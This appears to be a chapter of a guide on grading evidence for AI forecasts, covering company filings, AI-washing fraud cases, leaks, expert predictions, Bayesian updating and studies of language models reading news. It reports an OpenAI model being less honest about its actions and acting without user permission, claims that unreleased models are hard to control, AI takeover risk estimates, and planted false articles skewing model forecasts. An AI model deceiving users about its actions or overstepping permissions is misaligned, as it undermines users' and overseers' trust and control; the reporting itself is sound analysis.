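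### Why filings carry more weight

Nvidia described the same plan in a press release and a filing, and the filing was the better guide, mainly because of legal liability. In the United States, a company must file a registration statement before it sells shares to the public. If the statement contains an important falsehood, investors who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Misleading press releases are also illegal, but investors who sue over one generally have to show intent or recklessness, which is much harder. Once the shares are trading, the company's chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its quarterly and annual reports, and outside auditors check the annual accounts.

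Companies risk liability if they make things up in a filing, but managers still choose which operating figures to publish and how to define them, and auditors don't normally check those figures. A count of active users or Anthropic's figure for the share of code written by AI therefore deserves less trust than revenue, even in the same document. Managers also estimate things that nobody can yet know, such as how long a chip will stay useful. Lawyers add long lists of risks, many of which will never happen, so a warning in a filing is a weak signal unless it is new or unusually specific.

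In a filing on 2 November 2026, shortly before going public, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026). Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

The filing is strong evidence that Anthropic has promised its suppliers enormous sums, and that its managers expect, or at least need, revenue to grow several times over. It is only moderate evidence that Anthropic will spend $895 billion, because suppliers may build late and the parties may renegotiate, as Nvidia and OpenAI did. A forecast that uses the total also needs to take from the notes to the accounts which years it covers, how much Anthropic could cancel and how much depends on suppliers delivering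 first. The total is very weak evidence that the computing will pay for itself.

Double counting is easy here too. If a filing by Anthropic reports a contract with a cloud company, the cloud company's filing may report the same money as a backlog of future sales, in which case the two filings count as one item.

Even audited accounts can support different headlines. Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, and its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. A reporter could use either number accurately, but the operating loss is far more relevant to whether Anthropic's business covers its running costs.

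### When people do the work

Some companies claim to use AI when they use little or none. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false statements about their use of AI. According to the SEC, Delphia had told clients for years that it used their data to make its predictions, but it had built nothing that could do so.

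Other companies have a real product but hide how much it relies on people. Presto Automation sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, although people had to help with the vast majority of orders. By late 2023, Presto had mentioned in its own filings that workers in places such as the Philippines helped with more than 70% of orders. A reader of those filings could have known this more than a year before the SEC acted.

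In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas made them by hand and the rate of automation was effectively zero.

The Nate case shows a weakness in the "verified" grade. An independent reviewer could have bought a pair of shoes through the app, received them and truthfully reported that the app worked. This test would have verified that the app could complete a purchase, but not that software rather than people completed it. For any claim that AI has replaced human labour, a searcher should look for the share of tasks completed without human help, and for who measured it. Job advertisements for large numbers of contractors are useful evidence against such a claim.

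These cases don't show how common the practice is. Regulators bring few of them and probably choose the clearest, so the number of cases mostly reflects how hard regulators are looking.

An extravagant goal needs different treatment from a false claim. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advertisement about replacing a billion lines of old code with Rust by 2030, at a million lines per engineer per month. It calls the suggestion that a few engineers could modernise huge programs in months dangerously naive. Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* says that the goal got a lot of press, that Microsoft later stressed it was long-term research, and that such a rewrite would probably never be possible.

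The critics were right that a job advertisement is not evidence of an ability. But over 11 days with Claude, Sumner got through old code at a rate of nearly 1.5 million lines a month, which is faster than Microsoft's target. That was one program with excellent tests, so the company-wide goal is still speculative. An inflated promise is no reason to raise a forecast, or to lower it because the promise sounds silly.

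### Finding notices and filings

The daily Pentagon list is the quickest source for American government contracts, and it includes a number for each agreement. USAspending, a free government database, shows how much money agencies have obligated since. Defence data usually appears there about three months late, so a missing recent entry is weak evidence that no money was obligated. OpenAI's agreement number has hyphens in the Pentagon notice (HQ0883-25-9-0012) but not on HigherGov, so a search may need both forms. The European Union publishes larger tenders and awards in Tenders Electronic Daily, and Britain has a similar service, Find a Tender.

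American company filings are free on EDGAR, the SEC's database, whose full text is searchable back to 2001. The S-1 is the registration statement for a first share sale, the 10-K and 10-Q are the annual and quarterly reports, and the 8-K covers major events between them. Useful search phrases include "purchase commitments", "non-binding", "definitive agreement" and "no assurance". Companies sometimes attach contracts as exhibits, with prices blacked out. Comparing a passage with the same passage in the previous quarter's report is often the fastest way to find what has changed, because lawyers reuse old wording unless they have a reason to change it.

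In the log, each deal needs separate columns for the sum announced, the ceiling, the sum obligated and the sum paid, plus the date these were last checked. Empty columns are worth keeping because they show which figures nobody has established yet. In the United States, companies that have never sold securities to the public file very little financial information, so most of what outsiders learn about their finances comes from interviews and leaks.

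## Grading leaks, insider statements and expert predictions

Interviews and leaks often mix statements about the present with predictions, and a person may be well placed to make one but not the other. On 16 November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit parent. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%.

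The claim about break-ins is asserted. Christiano sits on the foundation's safety committee, so he is well placed to know about intrusions at OpenAI, but less so about those at Anthropic. The takeover estimate is a prediction and therefore speculative, so belief in it has to rest on his arguments and his forecasting record.

### Four questions about a leak

Grading a leak starts with how many people the reporter spoke to and whether they learned the facts separately. Ten employees who heard a rumour from the same engineer count as one source.

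The next factor is how directly the source knows the information. Someone who ran a test or read a memo has firsthand knowledge. The phrase "familiar with the matter" can describe the person who wrote the memo or a friend who heard about it secondhand.

Sources may also want to stop a project, damage a rival or make their employer sound impressive. A claim that goes against the speaker's interests is more believable than one that serves them, but many claims do both. For example, a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises how powerful it is.

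Finally, the company may confirm or deny the story. A refusal to comment is almost no evidence, because many companies refuse out of habit. A specific denial is stronger evidence, and so is a reply that avoids the central claim when the company could easily have denied it.

### A cancelled release

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision on the record in an interview for that report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), so the questions about unnamed sources hardly matter here. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) makes the story sound like a leak that the company later had to admit, because it says OpenAI confirmed the decision after the *Journal*'s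 report.

Jain told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken, and that it more often pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. This was a damaging admission about a product weeks from launch, which makes it more credible. It also made OpenAI look careful after a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving.

OpenAI's cancellation of the release is documented, because the company's public statement is an original record of its own decision. The claim that the model fell short in alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people want, is asserted, because outsiders cannot inspect the tests through an interview. Zeff also calls the decision one of the clearest signs so far that misbehaving agents could hold back the industry. That is a prediction, and one cancelled model is weak support for it.

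Small changes in wording altered the claim as other outlets repeated it. Zeff reports "higher" levels of deception than in the previous model, and Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, keeps the comparison. Ray writes of "high levels of deception", which is a different claim, since a model can be worse than its predecessor and still rarely deceive anyone. OpenAI "scraps" the release in the *Journal*'s headline, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) suggests a delay. Zeff's account supports "scraps", because OpenAI planned to work on the safety of future models instead. All four articles rely on what OpenAI said, so they count as one item of evidence.

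### Two dozen unnamed sources

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story of 24 November, had far more sources but contains less that can be checked. More than two dozen people "familiar with the internal debates" described unreleased models at both companies and said that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. The story names none of these people, and some of them work outside the two companies.

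The number of sources makes it very unlikely that the debate is invented, but it does not show how many employees are worried. Even if 25 of the sources worked at Anthropic, they would equal only about 2% of the 1,334 Anthropic staff who answered a company survey in August. The sources may have described their colleagues accurately, but alarmed employees have more reason than others to call a reporter.

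Insiders have conflicting motives. Some fear that executives will put profit before safety, so they may hope publicity will slow a release. But employees who own shares could lose money if their company holds back its best products, which makes their statements more persuasive.

Neither company confirmed or denied the central claim. A spokesperson for OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. These replies mildly support the story. Anthropic's alignment lead had also written under his own name in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", so at least one senior employee holds a similar view.

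The story's claims therefore differ greatly in strength. The claim that staff at both companies are seriously debating whether to release their best models has unusually good support. The companies are also said to have unreleased models that are much more capable than their public ones, and part of this is visible from outside, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

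The claim that the models are "difficult, if not impossible" to control in internal tests has much less support. Mills does not describe the tests in enough detail to tell whether the models are difficult to control, and might need more work, or impossible to control, and might need to be switched off. The article's headline, about models "too powerful to ever release", is a prediction that some of the sources reject because they think the problem can be fixed.

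### What became of Q*

The 2023 reports about OpenAI's Q* project are old enough to grade again. One of Reuters' two unnamed sources said an internal message had acknowledged both the project and the letter that researchers supposedly sent to the board. OpenAI's spokesperson said the message had only alerted staff to media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. A searcher who logged "company confirms Q*" would have counted the same source twice.

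The claim that OpenAI had a promising project on mathematical reasoning held up well. A week after the story, Altman declined to discuss what he called an "unfortunate leak", which suggests the story had some basis. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its predecessor. The model's mathematical ability is not in doubt, but the link from Q* to o1 still depends on unnamed sources.

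Nobody has publicly established that the letter existed or that the board saw it. The claim that Q* led to Altman's dismissal is even weaker, because there is some evidence against it. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and in March 2024 the company reported the firm's conclusion that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary, so readers can't check the evidence behind this conclusion either. It is still better evidence than the original story, because WilmerHale interviewed members of the old board.

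A reader who believed the whole story in 2023 and a reader who dismissed it would both have been wrong about something important.

### Forecasts that answer different questions

Three sets of predictions from 2026 answered different questions, which explains much of their apparent disagreement about how soon AI will transform the world.

Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report Anthropic's survey of staff and the public about AI abilities and jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, draws on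 a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments).

| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November | Will AI take over within a year? | Closer to 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November | Will there be superintelligence within a year, if the industry does not slow down? | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" |
| Anthropic staff, August | Will AI be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030? | 91% expect so |
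| US adults, August | The same | 39% expect so |
| Panel experts, April–May | Will most panelists agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and if so, when? | 80% likely; median year 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters, April–May | The same | 80% likely; median year 2047 |

Christiano's estimates should be reported with their conditions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports a three-year risk near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would give about 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³). The 10% and 50% figures are compatible if the risk rises each year, or if he expects the companies to take some precautions. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is stronger than the opening he quotes, in which Christiano calls it "reasonably likely" that many people would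 die in a takeover.

Anthropic's 91% is a share of people but is easy to mistake for a probability. If every employee thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was only 60% likely, all of them could still answer that they expect one. A Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives another figure that is easy to misread, 17.1% growth in the American economy in 2030. The researchers put each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model, and 17.1% was the median result for staff (5.4% for the public), not a prediction made by a typical employee.

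The panel's 2050 forecast also uses a demanding definition of AGI. A commercial system has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question asks when most panelists will agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it does. The 2050 date assumes that they will eventually agree. Multiplying the 80% chance that they ever agree by the 50% chance that any agreement comes by 2050 gives roughly 40%, so agreement would become more likely than not in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

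Questions about what people will later agree on can confuse even the organisation that asks them. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the LEAP panel after critics found an error of this kind, as comments on its *Introducing LEAP* show.

Some real disagreement remains between Christiano and the panel. A superintelligence would probably meet most of the panel's definition of AGI, and Christiano thinks there is about a one in three chance of one within a year. The median expert gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it arrives this century. The experts answered about six months earlier, before the hundreds of mathematical results that Christiano cites in support of his view. The timing may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

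### How earlier forecasts turned out

Experts and superforecasters have underestimated how soon AI would do well on some well-known tests of ability. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better. A 50% guess would have scored 0.25.

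A later forecast was right about the event but probably wrong about its timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These famous problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a million-dollar prize. The proof came about a year after the forecast. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60% chance over 15 years would mean about a 6% chance in the first year.

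The 2026 panel's forecasts started to look too low before the survey had closed. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI agent could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80% success on METR's test. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public expected 3. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

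These examples are partly a selection of the most striking misses. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and an institute is more likely to publicise a 2.3% forecast that came true than a dull one that was about right. There is also a second sign that forecasters react too slowly. Forecasters who have already allowed for everything known should, on average, revise their dates later about as much as earlier. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates. The median date in one large survey of researchers moved 13 years closer in a single year.

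Sarma and colleagues treat this agreement between methods as a stronger signal, although the people behind all three follow the same news. They also warn that few AI forecasts have resolved so far, and that wording alone can shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years.

Some predictions about jobs and adoption have been too fast. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares American businesses' predictions of their own AI use with their actual use between 2023 and 2026. Adoption was slower than they expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to their predictions. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that an expert forecast about a test score is too slow, but not to suspect the same of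 a forecast about employment.

### Do insiders deserve extra weight?

The best argument for listening to insiders is that they see models months before anyone else, as OpenAI's staff did with GPT-4. Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are the best placed to track how far AI is automating their own research, and that outsiders' inferences will be much less reliable. Insiders have also long expected faster progress than the panels have, and in mathematics, at least, forecasts of faster progress have been more accurate lately.

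People who doubt AI seldom apply to AI companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity, with both true believers and people hoping to gain from its share sale. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an employee would predict a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 if one were coming, and an 85% chance if not. The prediction then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Multiplying the ratios for 1,334 such answers would overstate the evidence, because the staff share an employer, many of the same friends and a reason to have joined.

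The survey casts some doubt on how much private knowledge matters. Staff and the public largely agreed on what AI can do now and differed mainly about the future. If the staff's optimism came from secret models, they might have rated current AI much higher than the public did. But they may have answered only about public models, in which case this shows little. Staff do report much larger benefits at work. Among people who use AI in their jobs, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults said a task takes a quarter of the time or less. But programmers probably gain more from today's AI than nurses or builders do, so the staff's gains may be real but a poor guide to the wider economy.

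People with private knowledge still disagree about the long-range questions. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, so a reporter can find an expert to support either an alarming or a calm story.

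Insiders' statements deserve a lot of extra weight when they concern what their company has built, and some when they concern what it will release in the next few months. They deserve little extra weight on questions such as unemployment in 2030, where insiders have no special access to evidence. Laboratory leaders' statements about the pace of their own research deserve a moderate amount, because the leaders have the data but also choose what to disclose.

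### When an opinion should change a forecast

Experts' reasons are often more useful than their numbers. Christiano points to the recent mathematical results and to a finding by METR. A searcher who has already raised a forecast because of those results should not raise it again because Christiano found them impressive. His board seat would matter more if he had hinted at something outsiders cannot see, but he stressed that he spoke as a private citizen. He does add the judgement of someone who once led alignment work at OpenAI and later ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), which is worth something, though less than new evidence.

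A change of mind is usually better evidence than a long-held view, because it removes much of the effect of selection. The 2026 panel repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These are mostly the same people with the same temperaments, so they probably changed their answers because of something they learned. The shift is only modest evidence for a larger impact, partly because much of what they learned was already in the news.

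Expert opinion is also a sensible starting point when there is no base rate, as with AGI. A panel's median is then better than one famous person's estimate, provided the panel answered the right question recently enough.

Some opinions are hard to test. If there has been no takeover by November 2027, that will hardly count against Christiano, because he gave that outcome a probability of about 90%, only slightly lower than the 99% from a sceptic who gave takeover a 1% chance. His estimate for superintelligence is a better entry for the log. If none appears, he will have given that outcome about 67% and a sceptic perhaps 99%, which is a larger difference. The result counts only if the industry has not slowed down in the meantime, so the log should include that condition as well as the number.

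## Turning graded reports into a changed probability

After grading the reports, filings and opinions in the log, the searcher has to decide how far they should move a forecast. The arithmetic comes from Bayes' rule and takes a minute. Choosing the numbers is harder, since most are estimates.

### From 10% to 25%

Suppose an AI company has announced a new model for next month, and the claim is that it will postpone or cancel the release. Of the last 20 releases that companies announced with a date, two slipped or disappeared, so the base rate is 10%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

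A newspaper then reports, citing two employees, that the model failed an internal safety test. The searcher estimates that such a story would appear before 45 of 100 delayed releases and 15 of 100 on-time releases, a likelihood ratio of 3.

The searcher next converts the base rate to odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying these odds by 3 gives 0.333. The searcher then converts the new odds back to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, and 0.333 / 1.333 is 25%.

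The release will therefore probably still go ahead. Someone who forgot the base rate and started from 50% would have reached 75% from the same story.

Using odds also keeps the probability between 0% and 100%. Multiplying the odds by 3 raises a probability of 10% by 15 percentage points, to 25%, but raises 90% by only about 6, to 96%. Adding 15 points to 90% would give 105%.

### Five newspapers and one source

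By the evening, four other outlets have repeated the story. If the searcher gives each of the five reports a ratio of 3 and multiplies the ratios, the combined ratio is 3⁵, or 243, and the forecast rises to 96%.

Under Bayes' rule, the reports' likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the reports are independent once the outcome is fixed. Among releases that slip, one report must not make another more likely, and the same must hold among releases that go ahead. The four outlets' copies are not independent, because the outlets would have repeated the story whether or not it was right. Given the original, each copy has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the forecast should stay at 25%.

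The searcher therefore groups reports by common origin and gives each group one ratio. A low effective number of sources can indicate that much of a log comes from one origin, but the searcher has to read the attributions to tell which reports belong together.

Some reports are partly independent. If another newspaper finds a second employee who describes the failed test, the searcher asks how many times more likely that report is if the release will slip than if it won't, *given that the first story is already out*. The answer might be 1.5, since the two employees may have heard the same office rumour. The forecast then rises from 25% to 33%.

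Forecasts can share an origin too. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that every language model tested with access to the market price converged on that price without reliably beating it. A market price and the forecast of a model that has seen it therefore belong in one group.

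### How a grade limits a ratio

The ratio for the newspaper story depends on whether the model really failed the test and on how much a failed test would matter. The four grades concern only whether it failed.

Suppose companies find such a failure before 50% of the releases that slip and before 5% of the others. Anyone who knew the model had failed would use a ratio of 10, but a newspaper reader can't be sure. If the press reports 80% of real failures, and reports a failure in 10% of cases where there was none, the story appears before 45% of releases that slip (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) and before 13.5% of the others (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95). The ratio is 3.3, so the original estimate of 3 was about right.

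A better grade means a lower chance of a false report. The rates below are again only illustrations, and searchers can eventually replace them with better ones from their own logs.

| Grade of the report | Chance of such a report if there was no failure | Ratio | Forecast, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 0.1% | 9.8 | 52% |
| Documented | 2% | 6.9 | 44% |
| Asserted | 10% | 3.3 | 27% |
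| Speculative | 30% | 1.7 | 16% |

The ratio for this claim can't exceed 10, whatever the report's grade, because 10 is the ratio when the test is known to have failed. For a claim unrelated to the test, such as a rival's plan to cut prices, the ratio is 1 even if the failure is verified.

An asserted item can still have a very large ratio. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a forecasting system built from language models, gives the example of a market on whether xAI would release its Grok 4 model before the end of 2025. On 27 June Elon Musk announced that it would come out just after 4 July, and the market's odds jumped to 95–99%. The traders had only his word, but he ran the company, and the release could have slipped by nearly six months and still met the market's deadline.

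### When only successes get publicity

Companies usually announce the trials that worked, so the likelihood ratio for an announcement depends on how many trials they ran. Suppose a useless tool passes a trial 5% of the time by luck and a good one passes 60% of the time. If the company planned a single trial and the tool passed it, the ratio is 12, which raises the probability that the tool is good from 10% to 57%.

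Now suppose the company ran 20 trials and would have announced any pass. A useless tool would pass at least once 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and a good tool almost always would. The ratio falls to about 1.6 and the forecast reaches only 15%, although the press release might be identical. This is why it was useful to learn that OpenAI's October mathematics papers came from about 4,000 problems. If a company doesn't give the number of attempts, the searcher should assume there were several and use a small ratio.

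Publicity also distorts base rates. Someone who collects AI products from old headlines and counts how many succeeded will miss those that disappeared quietly. A list made before the outcomes were known, like the conservation scientists' 15 issues, is a much safer starting point.

### When silence is evidence

Silence also has a ratio, which is the chance of hearing nothing if the claim is true divided by the chance of hearing nothing if it is false. In the example, no story appears before 55% of the releases that slip and 86.5% of those that don't, so the ratio is 0.64. A month without bad news should lower the forecast chance of a slip from 10% to about 7%. The effect is small because companies often keep failed tests secret.

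Silence is much stronger evidence about events that nobody can hide. If the press would report a court ruling in 98 of 100 cases and never invent one, finding no report lowers the probability of a ruling from 10% to about 0.2%.

This works only if the searcher looked where the report would have appeared. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight recent models on 287 questions as they stood on 1 July 2026. The models could search a news archive, filtered web pages or both. In technology, health and culture, the models gained more when they had the web as well as the archive. Questions in these subjects often depend on pages from companies and regulators, which a news archive may lack. The differences in single subjects could be due to chance, but this explanation is plausible and applies directly to AI releases.

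One question was whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. No model put the probability above 35% after searching. In the records Wang and colleagues examined, the models had relied on a gold coin's months-long production schedule. The Mint then released a $1 coin on an unannounced fast track, so the lack of an announcement had been poor evidence against a release.

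The chance that an event will happen by a deadline also falls as time passes without it, and forecasters who forget this keep estimates that are out of date. For example, if an event has a 10% chance of happening within a year and is equally likely at any time, the chance is down to about 5% after six months without it.

### Testing and recording the answer

A fuller record for the postponed release might look like this.

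| Entry | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate: 2 of 20 dated releases | 10% | 5–20% |
| Newspaper story and its four copies (asserted) | Ratio 3 | 1.5–6 |
| Company removes the release date from its website (documented) | Ratio 4 | 2–8 |
| Chief executive says the launch is on schedule (asserted) | Ratio 0.8 | 0.6–1 |

The executive's ratio is close to 1 because executives say this about most launches, including some that are delayed. Multiplying the base odds by all three ratios gives odds of 0.111 × 3 × 4 × 0.8 = 1.07, or a probability of 52%.

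Before writing down 52%, the searcher tries other plausible numbers. Varying the newspaper's ratio from 1.5 to 6 moves the answer from 35% to 68%. With the same base rate, setting all three ratios to their lowest plausible values gives 17%, and setting them to their highest gives 84%. The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but 52% is still a rough figure. If a decision would be the same at 35% and 68%, the searcher can stop. Otherwise, the best use of another hour is to check whichever estimate changes the answer most.

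The grouping also needs checking. If the reporter called the employees after noticing the missing date, the newspaper story and the website change are not fully independent, and 52% is too high.

The record should include the date, the wording of the claim, the reason for each ratio and the date of the next review. Between reviews, the forecast should change only when new evidence arrives or a deadline passes. *FutureSim* (2026), which replays past events to language models, found that repeated updates without new evidence made GPT-5.5 steadily more confident, until its forecasts were badly overconfident.

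### What small language models do with news

The best available evidence on whether reading news improves a forecast comes from experiments that give a language model the same questions with and without articles. Researchers can't run the same comparison on a person, because a person can't forget the news and forecast again.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, used 500 questions from forecasting sites, all with known outcomes. Only 15% of the events happened. For each question, their software searched 17.4 million news articles, using only pages that a crawler had saved in the 60 days before the forecast date, and passed summaries to a small open model.

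Adding news worsened the Brier score of the model Qwen2.5-7B from 0.159 to 0.250, the same score as guessing 50% on every question. Its average forecast rose from 33% to 49%. Yet it ranked the questions slightly better. In random pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, it gave the higher forecast to the one that happened 72.2% of the time, up from 70.7%. A second small model, Hermes, showed the same pattern, and its Brier score worsened from 0.192 to 0.226. The articles contained some information, but the models raised their forecasts far too much.

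The average forecast also rose with the number of articles, from 20% with none to 46% with three to five. Heavily covered events may be more likely to happen, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that articles raise forecasts. But the average for the same 500 questions also rose when the models had news.

The same articles had practically the same effect whether they were labeled as coming from a major news agency or an obscure site. Lu and Zhang also found that false articles planted in the archive could shift these forecasts a long way. Genuine coverage misled the models too, such as a report of an apology letter from Volodymyr Zelensky to Donald Trump. Lu and Zhang suspect that the models treat anything on the right topic as strong evidence.

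Two changes helped. Asking Qwen for a separate forecast from each article and taking the median improved its score from 0.250 to 0.222, probably because the articles' effects could no longer add up. Giving it fewer articles and telling it to weigh base rates heavily and distrust single-source reports improved the score to 0.184, which was still worse than its score without any news. Ignoring the articles and answering 15% to every question would have scored 0.127, better than all these versions. The market price scored 0.074, so useful information existed.

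*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) tested whether small language models revise their forecasts in the same direction as human forecasters when news arrives. It paired questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with 1,613 news items and compared each model's revisions with changes in the human forecasters' average. Giving models the whole sequence of news instead of only the latest item brought no consistent gain. For the two larger models, agreement with the human forecasters fell by about three percentage points, to 32% and 30%. When asked only whether a forecast should go up, go down or stay the same, the larger models more often answered "up" after reading the full sequence, in cases where the human forecast had not changed.

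They also found that models usually changed their forecasts too little, which seems to contradict Lu and Zhang, but the tests differed. Yuan and colleagues supplied headlines instead of article summaries and compared the models with a crowd instead of with the outcomes. Their software also matched headlines to questions automatically, so some of the news may have warranted little change in the forecasts.

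### Why news helps stronger models

Newer and larger models generally benefit from news. In the study by Wang and colleagues, searching improved the scores of all eight models. Converted to ordinary Brier scores, GPT-6 Astra's results improved from 0.209 to 0.173. Those of the weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B, improved least, from 0.247 to 0.233.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events and found that research tools improved the forecasts of all 12. Many of the questions had several possible answers, and the paper's version of the Brier score adds up the errors across all of them, which makes the scores higher. With the tools, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 0.650 to 0.554, compared with 0.498 for the market. The models' scores improved about ten times as much between dates separated by the most new evidence as between dates separated by the least. This is what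 should happen if the models respond to information rather than to the amount of text.

Part of the explanation is that stronger models judge articles better. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, the economist Janna Lu (2025) gave 12 models the same news summaries. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135, while the much smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.274, worse than answering 50% every time. Lu did not test the models without news, so some of the gap may come from other abilities.

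How a model searches also affects its accuracy. *AIA Forecaster* compared fixed searches, where the model writes three queries in advance, with searches where it can follow up on what it finds. On one set of questions, the system scored 0.123 without any search (lower is better). With the weaker of two search services, it scored 0.122 using fixed queries and 0.118 using follow-up searches. With the better service, it scored 0.117 using fixed queries and 0.114 using follow-up searches. Lu and Zhang used fixed queries, which probably made their models' forecasts less accurate.

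*AIA Forecaster* also explains why some earlier researchers saw no benefit from news. They had included the market price in the prompt, and the price already reflected much of the information in the articles. In a test on live markets, where no outcome could leak, the system had no access to prices. It scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without search, though only 64 of those markets had closed.

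Reading appears to matter more than searching. In Wang and colleagues' study, the models that opened the most pages gained the most from tools. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it opened less than one page per question and gained relatively little. Ye and colleagues found that a model's improvement correlated more closely with how much new evidence it wrote down than with how many searches it ran. Both findings are correlations, across eight and 12 models, so they are suggestive at best.

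Ye and colleagues' study makes news look somewhat better than it would in practice, because they kept only questions for which their archive held enough evidence and removed near-identical articles beforehand. A person reading ordinary news has to deal with thin coverage and duplicate articles.

Strong models still make mistakes that a searcher will recognise. Wang and colleagues found that news corrected the models on 41 questions and misled them on 11. On another 76, the models did worse than a 50% guess with or without news. One question was whether India would launch an uncrewed test of its Gaganyaan spacecraft by 15 September. The programme's head had said it would launch at the end of 2026 or later, but two models gave more weight to an older, more specific launch window relayed on social media. India did not launch the test by the deadline.

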